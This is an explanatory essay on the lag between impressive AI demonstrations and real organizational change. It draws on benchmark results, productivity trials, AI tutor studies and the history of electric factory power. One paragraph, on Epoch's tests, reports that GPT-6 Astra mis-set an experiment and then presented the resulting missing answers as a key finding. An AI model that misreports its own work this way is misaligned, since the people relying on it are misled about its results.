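# Why impressive AI demonstrations poorly predict when organizations change

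## What is a demonstration, and what does it mean for an organization to change?

Companies, public agencies and armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) by bringing AI systems into regular use. Economists and historians study adoption separately from technical progress because the two often move at different speeds. A machine that works in front of an audience may take years to change how a factory, an office or an army operates.

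In November 2026, the US company Anthropic released a model that, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects an AI system completes to a standard a client would accept. In the two weeks to November 1, 25.0 percent of US businesses with employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in at least one business function, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record of the Bureau's survey kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one is a share of projects and the other a share of businesses. But they show why AI has again raised the question of how long organizations take to rearrange their work around a system that can do part of it, and whether anyone can tell in advance.

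A demonstration is a showing, test or benchmark result in which an AI system does a task under conditions that its makers or testers chose. (A benchmark is a standard set of problems for scoring and comparing models.) Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harder Than the Task* that many benchmarks give the system a clear objective, access to the relevant information, freedom to act and fairly stable surroundings. Such a test measures technical difficulty, meaning the knowledge, reasoning and number of steps that the task itself demands. Organizational difficulty, which can be high when technical difficulty is low and vice versa, arises when somebody else has the information, when another person has the right to decide, or when colleagues want different outcomes.

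Barres and colleagues accept that a tester may need to hold the organizational setting constant to measure technical ability at all. But the result is then evidence of capability, meaning what a system can do when someone sets it up well, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

### Five stages after a demonstration

Between a capability and a changed organization lie at least five stages.

| Stage | What is true once an organization reaches it |
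|---|---|
| Usable product | It can buy or build the system in a form that works with its own records and security rules |
| Trial | Some staff use the system on real work for a limited time, and someone checks the results |
| Routine use | Staff use the system regularly, with a lasting budget and support; this is adoption |
| Organizational redesign | Managers have changed jobs, workflows, authority, training or structure so that the organization can use the system fully |
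| Visible effect | Output, costs or employment differ measurably from what they would otherwise have been |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the same process differently, into three phases: invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, gives a legal example: a new language model is an invention, a legal research product that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the product in large numbers. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and warns that evaluating a model does not reveal whether products are useful. Diffusion is still a broad category for a question about timing, because it includes both a firm three weeks into a trial and a firm that has rebuilt a whole department.

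*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) describes six gates that an AI project must pass within a firm: choosing a model, integrating it with existing systems, governance, workflow redesign, adoption across the workforce, and realized business value. Costa works at the technology services company HCLTech and based the gates on his own work with clients, not on measurement. If each gate lets through 60 percent of the projects that reach it, fewer than 5 percent pass all six (0.6^6 ≈ 0.047). Costa uses this kind of compounding to reproduce the low success rates that field studies report, but his pass rates are illustrative, and many other combinations would give the same result.

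He also places redesign before broad adoption, the reverse of the order in the table. Either order can happen. A new company may design its jobs around AI from the start, while an old one often adds the tool to existing jobs and considers redesigning them later, if at all.

### One insurance claim, followed through

Suppose a home insurer has 400 claims adjusters, who decide what the company owes after damage. A vendor shows the insurer's managers an AI system settling a claim for a burst pipe. The system reads the policy, a dozen photographs and a plumber's invoice, determines that the policy covers the ruined floor but not the pipe, subtracts the customer's deductible and calculates a payment of $3,850. The insurer's most experienced adjuster gets the same number. The managers now know that an AI system can settle this claim, but the vendor chose the claim, every document was in the folder,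 and the customer raised no objection.

Getting from there to a usable product is mostly a matter of fitting the system into the company. The insurer keeps policy wordings in one system and payments in another, customers send photographs by email, and some older policies exist only as scans. The insurer must decide whether to buy the vendor's product or build one on a general model, and then pay engineers to connect it. The system should have access only to the files that the employee using it may see. It has to keep a record of how it reached each figure, because a customer may dispute the payment a year later. The company's lawyers will want to know who is responsible if a claim is wrongly refused. A correct answer about the burst pipe removes none of these obstacles. Costa groups obstacles like them under six headings: data, identity and access, security and compliance, governance, change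 management, and cost.

For the trial, the managers choose one region and one type of claim, water damage under $5,000, and run the system for three months. An adjuster also works every file independently for comparison. This costs more than the old method because the insurer pays for the work twice. The managers also need to agree beforehand on what would count as success, which is hard because adjusters disagree with one another and the insurer has never measured how often. If the system matches the adjuster on 91 percent of files, the managers can't tell whether that is good until they know how often two adjusters match on the same files.

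An insurer at this point already counts as an AI user in the Census survey, which asks only whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate for finance and insurance at 33.9 percent in early May. That share may include both firms in the middle of a trial and firms that have used machine learning for years.

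Routine use begins when the system drafts a settlement for every water claim and an adjuster approves or corrects it. The insurer now buys licenses for all 400 adjusters, trains them, sets up a help desk and moves the cost from an innovation fund to the claims department's budget. It also needs to decide whether an adjuster who approves a bad draft is responsible for the mistake. If she is, she will sensibly read the whole file before signing, which uses up much of the time the draft saved.

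The insurer has adopted AI, but its depth of use is low. Depth of use means how many functions, tasks and working hours involve the technology once an organization has adopted it. The insurer uses AI in one function, on one type of claim, for a few minutes per file. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, makes a similar distinction by separately measuring use by the firm, use within each business function and use in workers' tasks.

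Redesign starts when the managers authorize the system to settle and pay small water claims without an adjuster, and move the adjusters to large, disputed or suspicious ones. Several other arrangements then no longer suit the work. Files closed per week becomes a poor measure of adjusters' performance, because they no longer handle the quick files. Trainees lose the simple claims they used to learn on. The fraud team relied on adjusters to notice odd invoices, so it needs another way to find suspicious cases, and the auditors need a method for sampling payments that no person approved. The company also has to negotiate pay grades, job descriptions and perhaps the number of regional offices, partly with people who stand to lose. The vendor can do little to speed up these changes, because they are not software problems.

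Whether an effect then becomes visible depends on what the insurer does with the time it has freed. If it settles claims in two days instead of twelve and keeps all its staff, customers gain but employment figures do not change. It could also leave posts empty as people retire, or take on more customers with the same adjusters. A change would show up in national statistics only after many insurers had done something similar. Many firms currently use AI without a visible effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, most of them at firms that use AI. Nine in ten reported no impact on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

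If the product takes nine months, the trial six, the roll-out twelve and the redesign twenty-four, and another twelve months pass before the accounts show a difference, the whole lag is 63 months, a little over five years. Three models could perform equally well on the burst pipe yet shorten that lag by different amounts. One that halves the first stage saves less than five months. One so reliable that the insurer can skip the double-checking might save a couple of years, and one that the regulator distrusts might save nothing.

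### Terms from economics

A general-purpose technology, such as electric power, is one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of business use of ChatGPT, notes a growing literature that classifies AI, and large language models especially, as one. The classification matters for timing because a technology with uses everywhere seldom arrives fitted to any one of them, so each user has to do some of the fitting.

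That fitting requires what economists call complementary investment, which is money and time spent on the data, skills, processes and equipment without which the technology yields little. In the insurer's case, the AI license may well be the smallest item. The larger ones are the engineers' work to join up the records, the hours adjusters spend in training and the months managers spend on new payment rules.

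Much of this spending creates intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as a redesigned claims process, a trained workforce or custom software. Official statistics miss most of this capital. When the insurer teaches adjusters to handle disputed claims, the national accounts generally record the spending as a cost, although they would record the same sum spent on a building as an investment.

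Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined inputs of labor and capital. Its growth is output growth minus the growth of inputs, with each input weighted by its share of costs. Suppose the insurer handles 5 percent more claims this year with 1 percent more labor and 6 percent more capital, and that labor accounts for 70 percent of its costs and capital for 30 percent. Combined inputs have grown by 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 percent, so TFP has grown by 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 percent. Economists use TFP to look for the effects of a new technology because it excludes output gained by hiring more people or buying more machines. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes any error in measuring inputs or outputs, such as the omission of intangible capital.

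### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim to test is that demonstrations are good evidence of what is possible and weak evidence of when organizations change.

After a successful demonstration, an observer should think it much more likely that the system is capable of such work in a real setting, given a good set-up. The adoption lag is the time from when someone demonstrates a capability to when it reaches a stated level of use or effect. Demonstrations are weak evidence of timing if knowing the date of one only slightly narrows the range of dates on which the change might come.

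This claim is about how predictable the lag is, not how long it is. If organizations always changed nine to eleven years after a demonstration, a forecaster could predict the date well by adding ten years. The demonstration would be a poor guide to timing if some changes took six months and others thirty years, and nothing in it separated the two. A forecaster also has to specify the stage of change. "Insurers will use AI for claims by 2029" could come true through many small trials, even if hardly any insurer had let a system pay a customer.

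The claim would be weaker if lags were similar across tasks and industries, or if organizations reorganized tasks in the order that AI systems mastered them, at roughly the same interval. It would also be weaker if the later stages steadily got shorter as models improved, because capability would then be setting the pace.

Some forecasters expect that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents their argument that highly capable systems might adapt themselves to an organization, remove obstacles to their own deployment and learn on the job, which existing AI cannot do. In the insurer's office, such a system would link the records itself and propose the new payment rules. Others expect regulatory approval, liability, organizational change and infrastructure to delay adoption however capable the systems become. Present evidence does not settle the disagreement.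 As the same work points out, slow integration would produce the small economic effects seen so far, but so would the early years of a transformation that later proves large. Fast sign-ups do not settle it either, because they are weak evidence of redesign.

The first half of the claim could fail too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on the group's own work tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models that top Epoch's index of capabilities. If that holds widely, some organizations have been slow to change simply because the systems cannot yet do the job. Costa disagrees, arguing that models are good enough and the obstacle is deployment. Part of Costa's argument is that the leading models now score almost alike, but the scores in Anthropic's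 own table undercut this. On the Remote Labor Index, the new model scored 41.3 percent and the next best 21.3. Historical cases such as electric motors and aircraft are easier to interpret, because one can at least establish that the machine worked before asking why its owners took so long to use it well.

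## What does a demonstration leave out?

The vendor chose the burst-pipe claim, and the insurer's managers saw the system settle it once. They didn't learn how it would do on a claim they had picked themselves, or whether a second run would also produce $3,850.

### Chosen tasks and best runs

A model's output varies from run to run, so a tester who runs each task several times can report either the share of runs that succeeded or the share of tasks solved at least once. The second figure is never lower and usually higher. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports both for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92 percent) and solved 20 of 21 tasks at least once (95 percent). If each task had three runs, the one task that the model never solved accounts for three of the five failed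 runs. Another attempt would probably fix the other two, but the 92 percent success rate is little reassurance to a buyer whose business depends on the unsolved task.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of runs. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which programmers all wrote the same small program, a web server in JavaScript, as fast as they could. Using the same task for everyone made their results easy to compare. But programmers spend much of their time at work changing large programs that other people wrote years ago, where new code can break old code.

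### When programmers brought their own work

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They ran the trial at METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from mature open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025.

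The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). An organization that judges a trial by asking the staff who took part could also mistake a slowdown for a speedup.

That result is out of date because it describes tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, although both confidence intervals included zero.

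METR itself considers the new data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to join for that reason. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Programmers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

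AI probably helps most on the missing tasks, so METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. An outside reanalysis supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6 percent speedup overall, but 12 percent on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large saving before the draw. Within about a year, AI has therefore probably gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up, though nobody has a firm figure for the speedup. Even a real saving on tasks may lead to a smaller financial gain for the firm. For future trials, METR is considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would be easier to measure but less like ordinary work, as the 2023 web server task was.

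### A project instead of a job

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) got closer to paid work by using projects that professionals had already completed for clients. They recruited 358 freelancers and bought 550 of their past projects, mostly for $15 to $200 each. After adding a few from other sources and discarding many, they had 240 projects, in fields including architecture, product design, video, games and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the product that the professional delivered. The median project had originally taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

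An AI system receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed scoring sheets but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best system met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. Models were already close to human level on shorter tasks such as writing and web search, so their scores on the more realistic test were far below their showcase results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November. The best result thus rose from 6 of the 240 projects to 38 and then to about 99 in thirteen months.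 Anyone who took the first score to mean that automating such work was many years away would have had to revise that view within a year.

The July results depended on the set-up as well as on better models. The Center gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI system to criticize the work before delivery. A firm that wants similar results has to provide a similar set-up.

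Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The same model fell short on nearly six in ten freelance projects.

Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out a good deal of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need contact with other people, physical work, or a long wait to tell whether they succeeded. They also took each brief from the professional who had already finished the job and checked that it contained enough information, whereas a freelancer often has to find out mid-project what the client wants. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high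 score to mean that AI could take over a whole occupation.

### Reliability over long work

Longer work gives a system more chances to go wrong. Suppose a job has *n* steps, each succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. On a 20-step job, a system that gets 95 percent of steps right would succeed about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and one that gets 99 percent right would succeed about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Both would look nearly perfect in a demonstration of one step, and a viewer would hardly notice the difference between them. To complete 95 percent of the jobs, a system would need to get about 99.7 percent of the steps right.

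Real errors are seldom independent. Suppose the system gets 99.9 percent of steps right on the tidy half of the insurer's files and 90.1 percent on the messy half. The average per step is still 95 percent, but the system now completes 98 percent of the tidy files and 12 percent of the messy ones, or 55 percent overall instead of 36 percent. The insurer can do better still if it can tell the two kinds apart and send the messy files to an adjuster.

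Linked errors can also do more harm than the formula implies. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of Epoch's tests of AI on the organization's own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A reader of the final report would have seen a plausible conclusion, but not the error that caused it several steps earlier.

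The other weak assumption is that one failed step ruins the job. If a checker catches and repairs four out of five errors as they happen, a system that gets 95 percent of steps right performs like one that gets 99 percent right, and its chance of completing a 20-step job rises from 36 to 82 percent. Programmers have long used automatic tests for this purpose. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic improved the freelance work in a similar way.

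The Center also compared success with the time each project had taken a human professional. The models' success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas it should have fallen if errors simply piled up. In coding alone, though, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives a reasonable warning about long chains of work that nobody checks, but hours of human work are a poor stand-in for the number of steps.

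### The cost of checking

A demonstration leaves out the time someone must spend finding the system's failures. Suppose a person needs *T* hours to do a job and *c* hours to check an AI system's version, and does the job from scratch if that version is no good. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, the person spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average. Trying the AI first saves time only if *c* < *pT*.

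For the median freelance project of 11.5 hours, an AI with a 2.5 percent success rate saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than 17 minutes. At 41.3 percent, the limit is about four and three-quarter hours. This helps explain how a technology can go from useless to worthwhile for a given job without any change in the organization. The calculation ignores the price of the AI, which isn't trivial. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with a median human price of $200.

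It also counts a failed attempt as worthless, which is too harsh. In the test by Hong and colleagues, the two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task, but a person could have used parts of it after finding and fixing the mistakes. The time saved depends on how easy the mistakes are to see.

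Having another AI system do the checking could cut the cost. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and tuned it on older models until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3 percent. But it passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

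One bathroom redesign project shows why the check failed. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, which it had made with an image generator, and a misshapen 3D model. A checker has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the problem, and current AI systems are still weak at that. The newer AI models' work looked better on the surface, so the check that had been good enough for older models was no longer sufficient.

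### Three AI tutors in real classrooms

An AI system may also do well in a test but achieve little in a particular organization because the test supplied context that the organization lacks. Recent trials of AI tutors help show this because they tested fairly similar tools in different settings. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. Those students had agreed to take part, and the study put each of them into a tutoring session. A school can't assume that its students will be willing to use an AI tutor or that each of them will end up in a session.

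Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) describes one in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial at their own institution, the University of Maryland. All three trials assigned the tool at random, by classroom, grade or instructor. The effects below are in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

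| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools, over eight weeks | Students below grade level in 18 middle schools, over two years | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors, over one semester |
| Tool | Guided Learning in Google's Gemini | Khan Academy exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | Study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o |
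| Place in the course | Teachers planned lessons around it | Students could message it during daily remedial sessions | Students could open it from the course website |
| Actual use | 69 percent reached the 12 hours requested | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15 percent ever used it |
| Effect | Math scores up 0.26 SD | Math scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year | Grades down 0.37 SD among sections of the same course |

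In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced the topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Students rarely had to decide whether to use the tool. Google calls this an integrated approach and warns against seeing it as a technological fix. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the lesson around it, because the comparison classes had neither Gemini nor the pair work. The estimated effect is also imprecise (0.03 to 0.49 SD), and stronger students gained more. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

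Schools in Tennessee set aside time for the exercises but not for conversation with the AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students sent Khanmigo a message in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The gains were about the same as those Khan Academy produces without AI. Khan Academy's founder prefers the estimate for a full year of active participation, 0.14 SD (Khan, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*), but that figure also covers the exercises and the tutor together. Oreopoulos told the news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

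The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. The assistant drew on readings and recordings that the instructors had selected, which is local material that demonstrations often lack. Almost three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1 percent asked for feedback on a student's own work. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutoring mode, and that a tool which 85 percent of students never opened could hardly have lowered average grades so much. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* confirms that the losses appeared even among students who had access but did not use it. Those courses may have differed in some other way, or being offered the assistant may have changed how people behaved. The trial is therefore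 poor evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, though it strongly suggests that giving students access to a tool doesn't lead them to use it.

Gemini was a newer model than GPT-4o, so quality may account for part of the difference between the trials, but it can't explain why most Maryland students never tried the assistant. In another trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and learning rose by 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised exams without AI. Low use is also an old problem. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, cites a rule of thumb that about 5 percent of students use educational software as its makers recommend. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, blame disappointing results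 more on the work schools must do to reorganize their routines than on the software.

### Who answers for errors

In an organization, a mistake that gets past the checker may lead to a refund, a lawsuit or a ruined relationship, whereas no client loses anything when a benchmark evaluator wrongly passes a freelance project. Suppose 1 percent of jobs contain an error that nobody catches, and each error costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200 per job, as much as the median freelance project costs, so a system could pass the time test above and still lose money.

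A vendor can take the blame instead of the employee who approved the work, but it will charge for the risk. Even a high success rate doesn't determine how the vendor and its customer should divide that risk.

### What better models can fix

Better models help most with the first few omissions. Their ordinary runs come closer to their best ones, and they are more reliable on long tasks because they make fewer errors and fix more of the ones they make. When a model is good enough at a task, an organization may hand the task over quite suddenly. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. People kept doing the other tasks, even though the scores on them would look respectable on a benchmark.

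A higher success rate leaves more room for checking, but an organization can safely relax its checks only if it knows how often the system fails on the organization's own work. The trouble with the automated judge suggests that some of this knowledge goes out of date with each new model.

Whether a model has the context it needs and whether people use it depend more on people. A stronger model can search a firm's records if someone gives it access, and it may learn to ask better questions. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure how well models ask questions, because the researchers removed projects that required talking to anyone. Khan Academy responded to low use of Khanmigo by making it open automatically during exercises, a product change that didn't require a better model. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found the most encouraging signs of lasting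 learning when the tutor was part of a routine that required students to master each exercise.

Responsibility for errors changes least when the system improves. Greater accuracy makes it cheaper to accept the risk of a wrong settlement, but the insurer's managers, its lawyers and the vendor still have to agree on who will accept it.

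## Why did electric motors and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Electric motors worked well long before they had much effect on factory output. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, but productivity growth in US manufacturing took off only after 1919.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the shift to electric power from the accounts of engineers and factory owners. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts ran from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts and belts ran from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. By estimates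 of the time, turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

At first, owners replaced the engine and left everything else alone. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, two motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The mill gained power from a dam upriver, but the weaving floor did not change.

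In the 1890s some factories switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that powered its own group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could stop one workshop, or run it overtime, without turning the shafts in all the others. Group drive also allowed new building shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central engine.

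Unit drive put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Managers could then place machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers handled materials less. Overhead cranes could run where belts had hung, and roofs could be lighter and have skylights. The U.S. Government Printing Office fit forty more presses into the same floor area. A growing firm could also add a department while the rest of the factory kept working, which the historian E. B. Kapstein considers the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company switched.

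### Coal savings and output gains

Salesmen first offered motors as a way to save coal. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was only 0.75 percent of total cost. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarized reports from factories that had gone electric. Output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were owners' own estimates, presented at engineers' meetings, and satisfied owners were probably more likely to speak up. But even if the estimates were considerably exaggerated, the output gains would still be much larger than the coal saving. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

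A trial that compared coal bills would therefore have shown only a small benefit, because the large one depended on rearranging the factory. Early supporters of the motor also misjudged where it would lead. ETHW's *How They Won the Market* reports that they valued it less for its savings than for its promise to revive small businesses and craft workshops. Small firms did gain when they could buy power from a utility, but engineers' journals were soon describing unusually large factory buildings.

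### Slow by which measure?

The economist Paul David made this history well known by comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. The table uses figures Devine collected. Both productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving factory machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
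| 1899 | Under 5 percent | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53 percent | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 percent | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors took about two decades to go from a twentieth of capacity to half. Devine calls the shift from steam to electricity perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use of the period. The productivity gains came later. By 1919 motors already supplied most of the power, yet output per unit of capital had fallen to half its 1879 level.

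The share of motors is a poor measure of how deeply factories used them, because it counts a basement motor turning old shafts the same as a motor on each machine, known as unit drive. Nobody collected figures on how motors were arranged inside factories. Devine infers that unit drive became the usual form only after the First World War, based partly on the fact that engineers were still debating it in 1926. Today's counts of firms that use AI also fail to show how deeply each firm uses it.

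Productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than before. Between 1919 and 1929, output rose 64 percent, while hours worked fell 5 percent and capital rose 8 percent. With the same weights as in the insurer's case, 70 percent for labor and 30 percent for capital, combined inputs fell by about 1 percent (0.7 × −5 + 0.3 × 8 ≈ −1). Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rose by about 65 percent in ten years, or about 5 percent a year. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) also reports growth of more than 5 percent a year, after about three decades of less than 1 percent.

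### Why owners kept working factories

Even when every new factory uses a better technology, most existing factories may not switch to it. Suppose a factory with shafts and belts makes a crate of goods for $100 in wages, materials and power, and a new electric factory could make it for $85. Building either kind costs $20 per crate, spread over the factory's life. A firm starting from nothing builds the electric factory because its total cost is $105 per crate rather than $120. A firm that already has the old factory can't get its $20 back, so it compares $105 for the electric factory with $100 for the old one and keeps the old one. It should switch only when repairs add more than $5 a crate to the cost of running the old factory, or when improvements take more than $5 off the cost of the new one.

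David and Wright consider this the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. It also fits the electric utilities' finding that firms putting up new buildings were much easier customers than firms with their own generators. A shoe factory in Maine was still running its line shafts from an electric motor in 1962.

Much of the technology around the motor was also unfinished. Under group drive, one motor could serve several machines because they seldom all needed full power at once. Unit drive gave each machine a motor big enough for its heaviest work, so the motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times that of the shared motor. Machines also came with pulleys for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook described only a trend toward building the motor into the tool. Alternating-current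 motors were cheaper and simpler than the older direct-current motors, but their speed was hard to vary, which was a drawback until more specialized machines made variable speed less important.

Cheap electricity arrived late too. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought power for 57 percent of it from utilities, which had larger stations and steam turbines. Some utilities also provided expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free, because a firm that simply bought motors could not count on a gain in productivity.

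The delay therefore had technical and economic causes as well as organizational ones. Sprague's motor could turn a shaft in 1885, but the cheap power and redesigned machine tools that made unit drive worthwhile did not yet exist. Predicting when the motor would affect factories would have required forecasting both of these, as well as the age of the existing buildings.

Events outside the factory also mattered. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 halted this flow. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less. David and Wright argue that higher wages, a strong climate for investment and the new factory designs reinforced one another. People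 who saw an electric motor demonstrated in the 1880s could not have predicted from it when Congress would restrict immigration.

### How much of the surge came from electricity?

David and Wright point out that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. Productivity in the remaining group, transportation equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. A general-purpose technology would produce such a widespread surge, but so might higher wages across the whole economy.

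In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to question whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007) describe and dispute their test in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*. Moser and Nicholas counted how often patents from 1976 to 2002 cited American patents from the 1920s. If electricity was a general-purpose technology, inventors in many industries should have kept citing electrical patents. Electrical patents were broader and more original than those in other fields when granted, but they received fewer later citations, and from a narrower range of industries. Moser and Nicholas concluded that the growth of the 1920s owed more to scientific advance in general.

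Kander and colleagues reply that citations are the wrong measure for such a basic technology. Someone who patents a washing machine doesn't need to cite the electric motor of the 1880s, because everyone knows about it. They also object that the test doesn't measure productivity. Both objections seem right to me, but the first makes the theory hard to test, since either few or many citations could then count in its favor.

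Kander and colleagues tested whether electricity use and output per unit of energy moved together over the long run, using Swedish data that reach back to 1915 for metals and railways and to 1936 for machinery and chemicals. Power stations lose energy when they turn fuel into electricity, so an industry that buys electricity looks more efficient than it is. They corrected for this by recalculating the figures as if each industry had burned the fuel itself, and still found an effect in industries that used electricity for many purposes. This supports Devine's account of the factory, although the result concerns the productivity of energy, which was a small part of total costs.

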